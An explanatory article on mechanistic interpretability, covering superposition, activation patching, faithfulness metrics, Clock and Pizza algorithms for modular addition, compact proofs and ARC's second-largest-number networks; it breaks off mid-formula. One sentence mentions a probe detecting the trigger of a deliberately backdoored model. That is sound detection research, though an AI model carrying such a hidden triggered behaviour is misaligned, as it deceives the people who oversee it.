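# Short explicit descriptions of the distributed heuristics that neural networks learn

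## What it means to describe a network's behaviour compactly

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the training data. People choose the procedure and the data, but nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those rules by examining the inside of a trained network.

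A *compact description* of a network is a statement of what it computes that is much shorter than its weights and that a person can follow without running the network. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and every intermediate value, and that the obstacle to understanding is complexity. A printout of the weights describes a network accurately but explains almost nothing, and for a large language model it would run to billions of numbers. For a few small networks a compact description fits in a formula, but for many other behaviours nobody has found one. A common suspicion is that these behaviours come from many small rules of thumb, spread over many weights, with no single procedure behind them. Researchers disagree about whether a short description must exist at all.

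### The parts of a network

A neuron is the smallest working unit of a network. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. The output is called the neuron's activation. A common choice of function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and a constant of 0, the total is −2, so the activation is 0.

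Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for every token position, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds something to it. Attention heads carry information between positions: for each position, a head computes how strongly to draw on that position and each earlier one, and adds a mixture of their contents in those proportions. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) are banks of neurons that work on one position at a time. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues write the effect of layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step, as

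h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after the layer and h′_ℓ is the stream just after the layer's attention heads have added their part. Apply this repeatedly and the final stream turns out to be the numbers for the input token plus the contributions of all the components, a way of reading transformers that the survey traces to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At the end the network converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier next token. The gap between two logits, say for "are" and "is", is a convenient measure of any behaviour with two competing answers.

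Since all the components add to one running total, a transformer can reach an answer through many small pushes, with no central procedure.

### Three ways to get the same answers

A network's answers alone are not enough to determine what kind of process produced them, because many algorithms can solve the same task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe this as a common motivation for the field.

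In an invented example, a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 3 and has to answer whether they add up to at least 4. The correct answer is yes for six of the 16 possible inputs.

An algorithm would add the two numbers and compare the result with 4. A lookup table would store the 16 answers and compute nothing. A sum of heuristics could work like this, starting from zero and answering yes if the total ends above zero:

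- if at least one number is 3, add 1
- if both numbers are at least 2, add 1
- if at least one number is 0, subtract 1

None of these rules is reliable alone. The rule about 3s, for example, gets 13 of the 16 inputs right but fails on 0 and 3 (in either order) and on 2 and 2. Together the rules get all 16 right, as do the algorithm and the table. These three descriptions differ only when an input includes a number above 3.

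| Input | Correct answer | Total from the heuristics | Answer from the heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | no | 0 | no |
| 0 and 3 | no | 1 − 1 = 0 | no |
| 2 and 2 | yes | 1 | yes |
| 0 and 5 | yes | −1 | no |
| 1 and 5 | yes | 0 | no |
| 5 and 5 | yes | 1 | yes |

The algorithm gets the last three rows right, and the lookup table has no entries for them. The heuristics get one of the three right, more or less by luck.

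A *heuristic* is a rule that responds to a limited pattern in the input and pushes the output towards likely answers, without guaranteeing the right one. A *bag of heuristics* is a set of such rules whose effects add up to the output. A bag of three rules is a compact description, but a bag for a larger task may not be. If the numbers ran from 0 to 999, the algorithm would still take one line, while the table would need a million entries. The bag's length could be anywhere between the two, depending on how much regularity its rules exploit.

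### Why one behaviour spreads over many neurons

Heuristics often don't each have their own neuron, which makes a network's behaviour harder to describe compactly. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in an older vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes them as a direct obstacle to concise explanations. A neuron-by-neuron description has to list several unrelated roles for each neuron, and every neuron that shares each role.

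The leading explanation is *superposition*. On this view, a network represents more features (properties of the input or of the computation) than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Sparsity limits the interference, since neighbours are rarely active together.

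*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that stores three colours in two dimensions: red as (1, 0), green as (−1/2, √3/2) and blue as (−1/2, −√3/2). The readout for each colour takes the dot product of the stored vector with that colour's direction and sets negative results to zero. Pure red gives 1 for red and −1/2 for both green and blue, which become zero. Full red and green together give 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the readout recovers the right two colours at half strength. The scheme fails with three colours active. A dark red (one third red) and a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) are both stored as (1/3, 0), so no readout can tell them apart. Such collisions disappear if mixtures contain at most two colours. The paper proves similar results at larger scale for features that are either on or off. With *d*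 neurons and well-spread directions, a readout of this form can identify any set of active features up to a size on the order of √*d*, and typical random sets can be larger.

Superposition definitely happens in toy networks, but for large language models it remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature. Single neurons are also sometimes more usable than the argument implies. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with eight billion weights, makes verbs agree with their subjects in simple template sentences. About 200 MLP neurons (counting a neuron separately at each word position) were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost completely.

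### Tools for looking inside

One sentence from that benchmark begins "The athlete that the managers like" and should continue with "does", not "do". A rule that copied the number of the nearest noun would choose "do" to match "managers". Suppose somebody wants to know how a network gets it right.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the network's activations, here to predict whether the subject is singular. If it succeeds on new sentences, the information is present in a form that is easy to extract. This doesn't show that the network uses the information. The activations may contain leftovers that no later layer uses, or the probe may rely on something that is merely correlated with the subject's number. One safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels; if it does nearly as well, the first probe's success means little. A probe may be enough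 if the goal is only detection. Barez and colleagues describe one that, without any account of the mechanism, almost perfectly identified the prompts that triggered a hidden behaviour in a deliberately backdoored model.

*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the network on "The athletes that the managers like", saves one internal activation, and inserts it while the network processes the singular sentence. If the logits shift from "does" towards "do", the activation carries information that later computation depends on. This result is specific to the contrast between these two inputs, and a different contrast can pick out different components. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, states that the choice of the second input largely defines the task. If the logits don't shift,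 that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the activation, because a parallel pathway may supply the same information.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. Setting an activation to zero deletes all the information it carries. Replacing it with its average over many sentences, or with its value on another sentence, deletes only the information that varies between the sentences. For example, if every sentence in the set calls for a verb next, the replacement preserves that information.

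The choice of ablation method can change which connections count as essential. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its true mechanism was known. One of its connections carried only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. That connection was essential under zero ablation, but replacing its values with those from another input had no effect.

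A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that addresses superposition by learning to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of directions from a long list. A penalty keeps most of the list inactive on any given input. The hope is that each direction is one feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer and, according to Anthropic's summary, found more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons. Many of the features such methods find are much easier to label than neurons.

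Sparse autoencoder features are also less reliable than they look. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features reappear when a researcher repeats the training from a different random start. A feature for "starts with S" may fail to activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature activates instead. Mueller and colleagues tested how well different methods locate the variables a model computes with, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons. A list of features is best treated as one workable way of dividing the activations. Williams and colleagues doubt that a uniquely correct way exists, and would judge each by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

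### Measuring faithfulness

Patching and ablation let researchers propose a *circuit*: a subset of the network's components, with their connections, that supposedly produces a given behaviour. *Faithfulness* is how much of the full network's behaviour the circuit reproduces, on a stated set of inputs and by a stated measure. Mueller and colleagues use this formula:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

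Here m is the measure, usually a gap between two logits. N is the full network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. Suppose the average gap is 4 for the full network, 3.3 for the circuit and 0.5 with everything ablated. The faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5), or 0.8. A score of 0 means that the circuit's average gap is the same as with everything ablated, and 1 means that it matches the full network's.

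The score is a ratio that can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for two kinds of sentence that are easy to misread partway through. One circuit scored 0.20 and the other 3.48. The second circuit, when isolated, favoured one continuation far more strongly than the whole model did, presumably because the ablation had removed components that counteract this preference. A high score does not prove that the circuit contains everything relevant. To test that, Arora and colleagues also ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model, which should bring the ratio down to about 0 if the circuit is complete.

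### Three questions for every description

Researchers measure a description's length in rules, in neurons or, as in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), in the share of the network's connections that a circuit keeps. Length and accuracy have to be judged together, because the whole network is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at a series of sizes, from 0.1% of the connections up to all of them. Even a small circuit may need a long explanation, because a list of 200 neurons shows where a computation happens but not what it is.

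Faithfulness is the usual measure of how much of a network's behaviour a circuit reproduces. For a description in words or formulas, the equivalent is how often its predictions match the network's outputs. Either number needs to be reported with the set of inputs and the ablation method used.

The hardest test of a description is whether it lets a reader predict where the behaviour will appear or fail. A description can reproduce the network's outputs well and still fail this test. Suppose the network that judges whether two numbers add up to at least 4 really runs on the three heuristics. An investigator who has tested all 16 original inputs proposes that it adds the numbers and compares the sum with 4. That description is shorter than the list of heuristics and matches the network on every input tested. But it predicts a yes for 0 and 5, a pair outside the original 16, and the network answers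 no.

A circuit can fail on the same kind of input on which researchers tested it. One circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, is supposed to explain how the model picks the right name to finish a sentence about two people. Its discoverers reported that it recovers 87% of the full model's logit gap. Miller and colleagues looked at single prompts and found a wide spread around the average. The middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Overshoots and shortfalls partly cancel in the mean. They also measured better performance on sentences where the name that occurs twice comes first. The published explanation of the mechanism does not account for the spread, so nobody could have used it alone to predict which prompts the circuit would get wrong.

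## Modular addition and finding a maximum: descriptions checked by proof

Small transformers that do arithmetic are the most favourable case for compact description, because the task is exactly defined and researchers can run the network on every possible input. The best-studied task is addition modulo a prime number *p*, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 and keeping the remainder after division by *p*. A clock does the same with 12 (which isn't prime), so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock.

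### The Clock: addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got its training pairs right but did badly on the others, much as a lookup table would. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*. The team found periodic patterns throughout the weights and used them to work out the network's method, which later papers call the Clock.

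The Clock represents numbers as angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, a full turn plus 30°, and 30° is the position of 1. Researchers have since found that language models also represent numbers as angles.

The network stores each angle as two coordinates, its cosine and its sine. Two identities from school trigonometry turn the coordinates of two angles into the coordinates of their sum:

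cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The coordinates of 10 are (0.5, −0.87) and those of 3 are (0, 1). The identities give 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 for the cosine of the sum and (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for its sine, which are the coordinates of 30°. To pick an answer, the network scores every candidate *c* by the cosine of the angle between *c* and the sum. Candidate 1 scores cos 0° = 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

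The trained network uses several circles at once. On the circle with frequency *k*, each step from one number to the next covers an angle of w_k = 2πk/p. The logit for candidate *c* is approximately

logit(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

where α_k is a weight for each frequency. Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum at the right answer. One circle would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny: with *p* = 113, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the answer one above it about −2.

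The formula uses only five frequencies and five weights to describe a network with about 226,000 parameters, judging by its dimensions. It accounts for 95% of the variance in the 1.4 million logits (113 candidates for each pair). Most of the remaining 5% seems to be noise, since the loss (the error that training minimises) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ when Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the formula's values. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) treats the formula as established and uses it to check newly trained networks.

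The formula is less useful for predicting when the ability will appear. Nanda and colleagues measured how well earlier snapshots of the network did with only the five final frequencies. This score began to improve after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. So the network learned the Clock gradually, and the sudden jump came later, while weight decay (a pressure in training towards small weights) was removing the memorised answers. But the measurement requires knowing the final frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism.

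He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, come closer to a forecast, though of a different outcome, the frequency each neuron ends up with. They prove that in two-layer networks, frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The frequency that starts with the largest magnitude and the best alignment between the neuron's input and output weights wins, so the random starting weights determine the result.

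### The Pizza: the same task with a different formula

The Clock requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which a transformer can do with attention. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) compared a standard transformer with one whose attention is constant, so that it only averages the two inputs. Both learned to add modulo 59, but the network with constant attention seemed to use a different method, which the paper calls the Pizza.

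The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 3 on the clock face, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15°, at a distance of 0.26 from the centre of a circle with radius 1. The midpoint of 0 and 1 lies in the same direction at a distance of 0.97, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies directly opposite, at 195°. All the pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on this line through the centre. Doubling the angle gives the answer from either end of the line, since 15° becomes 30° and 195° becomes 390°, which is also 30°. Each possible answer has its own line, and the region around a line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

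The resulting formula has one more factor than the Clock's:

logit(c) = Σ_k |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which implies a specific weakness. Two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 10 and 4 or 9 and 3, have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish these pairs even though their sums differ (2 and 0). With a prime modulus *p*, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

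Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle of the network's number representations. Accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for particular values of *a* − *b*, as the formula implies. With three circles it recovered to 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on the others. In the standard transformer, accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*, and three circles were enough for 100%. The description thus predicts where a damaged network will fail, which the published account of the name circuit in GPT-2 could not do.

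Both intact networks add almost perfectly, so accuracy does not distinguish them, but two other measurements do. The first is how much the logit of the right answer depends on *a* − *b*, on a scale from 0 (it depends only on *a* − *b*) to 1 (it does not depend on *a* − *b* at all). The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the standard transformer scored 0.85. The second is how similarly the logits respond to small changes in the representations of *a* and *b*. The responses should match in the Pizza, which adds the two representations before doing anything else, but need not match in the Clock. The similarity was 99% for constant attention and 33% for the standard transformer.

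Later work disputes the distinction. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined groups of neurons that share a frequency in the two original networks. In both, the inputs to these neurons form the disc of midpoints that characterises the Pizza. They found the same in hundreds of networks they trained themselves, and conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks at a more abstract level. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to regularly spaced candidates (about every fourth number, for frequency 15 and *p* = 59), and the groups together leave only one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions.

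Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Zhong and colleagues classified networks mainly by their outputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concentrated on what enters the first layer of neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the better formula can also depend on how much of the network one includes. In a network with constant attention, the Clock formula explains 98% of the variance in the complete logits, and the Pizza formula explains 86%. The Clock fits better because most neurons also carry a weak second frequency, at twice the main one. Numbers opposite each other on the main circle land on the same point of the doubled circle, so the second frequency helps where the Pizza is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had found the reverse, with 99% for the Pizza and 75% for the Clock, but they had kept one circle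 at a time, which removes this correction.

### What the neurons compute

Neither formula explains how the MLP layer produces the cosines. Nanda and colleagues had characterised the layer's inputs and outputs. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that it doubles the angle, but only by running it on every input, so their description of the layer was a lookup table. Yip and colleagues explained the layer's computation for networks with constant attention.

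They found that each neuron has one main frequency *k* and a phase φ, an angle that shifts its response. Leaving out factors that all the neurons with this frequency share, and for a midpoint on the positive end of its line, the neuron's activation is

ReLU(cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ))

and it adds this activation, multiplied by cos(w_k c + 2φ), to the logit of each candidate *c*. The phase at the output is twice the phase at the input.

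A single neuron does not reliably identify the answer. For 10 + 3 on the clock face, the midpoint has an angle of 15°. A neuron with phase 0° has an activation of cos 15° = 0.97, and its output weights, cos(30° × c), are largest for candidate 0. A neuron with phase −30° has the same activation, but its weights are largest for 2. The correct answer is 1, and the two neurons' outputs add up to 1.67 for 1 and 1.45 for both 0 and 2.

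With many neurons whose phases spread evenly around the circle, the sum approximates an integral over a full turn:

∫ ReLU(cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w_k(a + b − c))

To see why, let u = w_k(a + b)/2 + φ. The first factor becomes ReLU(cos u) and the second becomes cos(2u − w_k(a + b − c)). Integrating their product over u gives ⅔ cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is the cosine that the Clock needs, multiplied by a constant. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to a numerical approximation of this integral.

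This makes the layer a bag of heuristics, but it has a compact description because the rules are all copies of one rule with different phases. The phases don't have to be evenly spaced. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a similar two-layer network with random phases answers correctly with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over neurons differs from the exact integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also wanted to prove a limit on this error without running the network on all 3,481 pairs. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so each rectangle's width and position limit its error, and the proof needs only one pass over the neurons. The resulting upper bounds range from 48% to 70%. These are informative, since only a bound of 100% or more would be worthless, but most are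 more than ten times the actual error. Some rectangles overshoot where their neighbours fall short, which reduces the total error, and the proof has no fast way to account for this.

The description also fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, excluding neurons dominated by a constant term. Those 100 networks had 358 combinations of network and frequency, and in 82% of these the actual errors were all below 10%.

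### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Yip and colleagues took their standard of evidence from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Anyone can prove how accurate a network is, without understanding it, by running it on every input. Someone who knows how the network works can skip most of the runs. So the length of a proof indicates how many runs the description saves, and the accuracy it guarantees indicates how well the description matches the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity together.

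Gross and colleagues tried the idea on transformers with one attention head and no MLP layer, trained to find the largest of *K* numbers, each between 0 and 63. With *K* = 4, the 151 networks they trained averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head finds the maximum by giving more weight to larger numbers and copying what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a 60 gets about 40 times the weight of a 57. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last number to the output hardly matter.

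When *K* is 4, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each extra number multiplies this by 64, so when *K* is 10 there are more than 10¹⁸. A brute-force proof for *K* = 4 takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues chose 4 because it was the largest value for which brute force was feasible.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. If a mixture of two smaller numbers can make the model miss the maximum, one of the two can do so without the other. The proof therefore only has to cover inputs with at most three different values: the maximum, the last number and one other. For the input 12, 30, 63, 5, it checks 63 and 5 together with 12, then 63 and 5 together with 30. The number of such triples grows only with the cube of the vocabulary size. This proof takes about 34 million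 operations, about four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. This is a few points below the true accuracy because the proof assumes the least favourable order of the numbers and counts an input as wrong whenever one of its simplified versions might fail.

Proofs that take less than cubic time cannot examine every triple. They group all the numbers that are well below the maximum and assume the worst case for them. They also take the worst case for the last number's direct effect on the output, separately from everything else. These worst cases may be impossible together, which can make the guarantee weaker than necessary. Suppose one part of a network adds something between −10 and 10 to a score, depending on the last number, and another part always subtracts the same amount. The true total is always 0, but the two separate worst cases add up to −20.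 Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of one part over to the other before taking worst cases. That change alone raises the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

The next saving comes from the attention scores. They form a table with 64 rows, one for each possible last number, and 64 columns, one for each number the head can attend to. The rows are almost identical. A single pattern, in which scores rise steadily with the size of the number attended to, is about 600 times stronger than the next strongest. A proof can use this pattern and bound the remainder. The same approach works for the direct path.

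| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Below cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Below cubic, without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Attention scores simplified | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Attention scores and direct path simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Attention scores simplified, matrices never multiplied | 2 million | 31.6% |
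| The same, with the direct path simplified too | 2 million | 28.3% |

The network's real accuracy is 99.92%, so a guarantee of 28.3% means that the proof is very pessimistic. The proofs in the lower half of the table also save little computation in practice at this vocabulary size. They simplify the attention scores and the direct path, but they all still have to check the head's copying in full, and Gross and colleagues could not shorten that step. They attribute this partly to not understanding how the network copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions.

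They tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 subcubic variants. Shorter proofs generally left fewer quantities to fill in by inspecting the network, from about a billion with brute force to 16,000 with the cubic proof and between 4,000 and 8,000 with the others in the table. They also compared proofs of the same length across networks. The guarantee tended to be higher where the attention table was closer to a single pattern, as expected if the guarantee measures faithfulness. The relationship was fairly loose, though, and in the clearest case the strength of the pattern explained 41% of the variation.

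### How small errors add up

Gross and colleagues identify one kind of pessimism as a key obstacle to short proofs. It arises in the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices. After the clearest patterns are removed from each matrix, the remainders look like random noise. The product of the four remainders is the error that the simplified description leaves out.

This error is actually harmless. It changes the difference between two scores in the same row by at most about 2, while raising a number by one changes its score by about 7, so the error is too small to reorder even neighbouring numbers.

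The difficulty is proving this without multiplying the remainders, since the proof is meant to avoid that computation. Each entry in the product of two of these matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If the signs of the terms are effectively random, most of the sum cancels, and 32 terms of size 0.1 typically add up to about 0.6. But a proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for all 32 terms having the same sign, which gives 3.2, nearly six times as much. Each further multiplication can increase the overestimate by the same factor, so after the three multiplications needed for four matrices, the limit could be about 180 times the typical error, even though none of the remainders was large.

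Gross and colleagues report several limits on the difference within a row for one network. Multiplying the largest amounts by which each remainder can stretch a vector (about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4) led to a limit of 43. Following the largest differences through the whole chain of matrices gave 97, and a cruder measure, based on the overall size of the entries in each matrix, gave 2,732. An error of 43 could outweigh a gap of six between two numbers, an error of 97 a gap of almost 14, and an error of 2,732 a gap of nearly 400, when the largest possible gap is 63. Multiplying some of the matrices first lowered the limit to 5.7 but took more computation. Switching from this method to the one that gave 97 accounts for the fall from 61.0% to 28.3% in the table.

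The errors are noise, so they have no pattern that a proof could use. The only evident way to show that they cancel in these particular matrices is to carry out the multiplication. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up across a network's layers. If they are right, a short description can be accurate without having a short proof. They suggest estimating typical behaviour instead of proving worst-case guarantees. Researchers have since tried this on even smaller networks.

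### Attempts on larger networks

Extensions from 2025 and 2026 have had more success with parts of networks than with whole ones. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a follow-up by Wu and colleagues on networks that learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. A more detailed explanation of these networks gave a tighter guarantee with a proof of the same length. But people had to write all these proofs by hand, one for each network and task.

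*Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one shared list of features. The proof carries an error limit from layer to layer. At each layer it multiplies the previous limit by the most that the layer can amplify a difference, then adds the layer's own error, so errors compound here too. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories, the method gave informative limits for single MLP layers but not for the full model. One source of error is that several features usually act on the same neuron, with the strongest contributing only about 30% of the total. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the share to 60% and reconstructed the activations almost as accurately, but the errors were still too large for a useful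 guarantee about the whole model.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on how far a sparse autoencoder or similar stand-in can depart from the layer it describes when words are swapped for synonyms. This is a more modest goal than proving how well a language model performs. In GPT-2, the proven limits grew in later layers until, in their view, the features arguably no longer supported meaningful interpretation. Loose limits alone cannot explain this growth, because the errors on deliberately chosen inputs grew too. Retraining one autoencoder to tighten its limit cut that limit by about 90%, but the proof could still guarantee only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features after such swaps. GPT-2 itself may be part of the problem, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases. Ladner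 and Althoff also had to treat each layer separately because their tools don't yet scale to a full model.

These newer guarantees cover a much narrower range of inputs than the proofs about finding a maximum, which apply to every possible input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise proves statements about attention, such as which positions receive the most, for a limited range of variations around one input.

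*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) builds networks that a solver can check, because attempts to find suitable circuits in trained transformers failed. The solver is a program that compares a small circuit with a symbolic rule over a stated set of inputs. It either confirms that their decisions agree on every input in that set or returns a counterexample.

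## Finding the second-largest number: a network of 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work of Gross and colleagues, has pursued their suggestion of estimating typical behaviour instead of proving a worst case. A *mechanistic estimate* is an estimate of a network's average behaviour deduced from its weights, without extrapolating from sampled runs. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 3 and 4 and no constant, and its two inputs are independent random numbers from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The weighted sum of these inputs follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, so the neuron's average activation is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0.

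An estimate, unlike a proof, may treat small errors as independent, as long as we revise it when someone points out a pattern. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* reports such an estimate for the transformer that finds a maximum. The estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proven guarantees were.

In January 2026 ARC published *AlgZoo*, a harder set of test cases consisting of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into one with 432 without fully understanding it, although the modular addition network that five frequencies describe so well has about 500 times as many parameters.

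### The task and the equations

These networks have to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 2, 5, 1, 4 the answer is the fourth position. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step to update a list of activations called the hidden state. With *d* hidden neurons and *n* numbers, x_0 to x_{n−1}, the equations are

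h_0 = 0

h_{t+1} = ReLU(W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t)

logits = W_oh h_n

W_hi has *d* weights, one for each neuron. W_hh has *d*² weights and connects each hidden state to the next. W_oh has *nd* weights and turns the final hidden state into one logit for each position. The network's answer is the position with the highest logit. ARC studied three sizes: two neurons and two numbers (10 parameters), four neurons and three numbers (32), and 16 neurons and ten numbers (432). All accuracies are for sequences of numbers drawn independently from the standard normal distribution.

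### Ten parameters: an almost exact account

When there are only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC built a network by hand that always finds it:

W_hi = (1, −1)

W_hh = rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1)

W_oh = rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

On the input (3, 1), the first step gives h_1 = ReLU(3, −3) = (3, 0). In the second step, the old hidden state contributes (−3, 3) and the new number contributes (1, −1), so h_2 = ReLU(−2, 2) = (0, 2). The logits are (0 − 2, 0 + 2) = (−2, 2), and the network picks the second position, which holds the 1. For any pair, the logits are x_1 − x_0 and x_0 − x_1.

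The trained network has the same pattern of signs, once ARC rescales its neurons in a way that leaves the outputs unchanged. Its weights are less tidy, though. Each neuron is linear for as long as it stays on or stays off, so the possible inputs divide into wedges around the origin, and within each wedge the second logit minus the first is

a_0 x_0 − a_1 x_1

with positive coefficients that differ between wedges. There are six wedges. In four of them only one neuron is active at the end, and it always favours the correct position. The other two contain the diagonal, where x_0 = x_1. There both neurons are active and push in opposite directions, so the network gets every case right only if a_0 and a_1 are equal. They are equal to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

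This mismatch tilts the boundary between the network's two answers away from the diagonal by 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin, so the network is wrong over a total of 1/2,048 of a radian. A full turn is 2π radians, and the inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction. The predicted error rate is therefore 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision. The analysis also predicts that the network fails only on pairs of almost equal numbers.

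### Counting surprise in bits

ARC has a strict standard for how good an explanation is, which it calls *surprise accounting*. The unit is the bit, the surprise of a result that had a 50% chance of happening. The formula is

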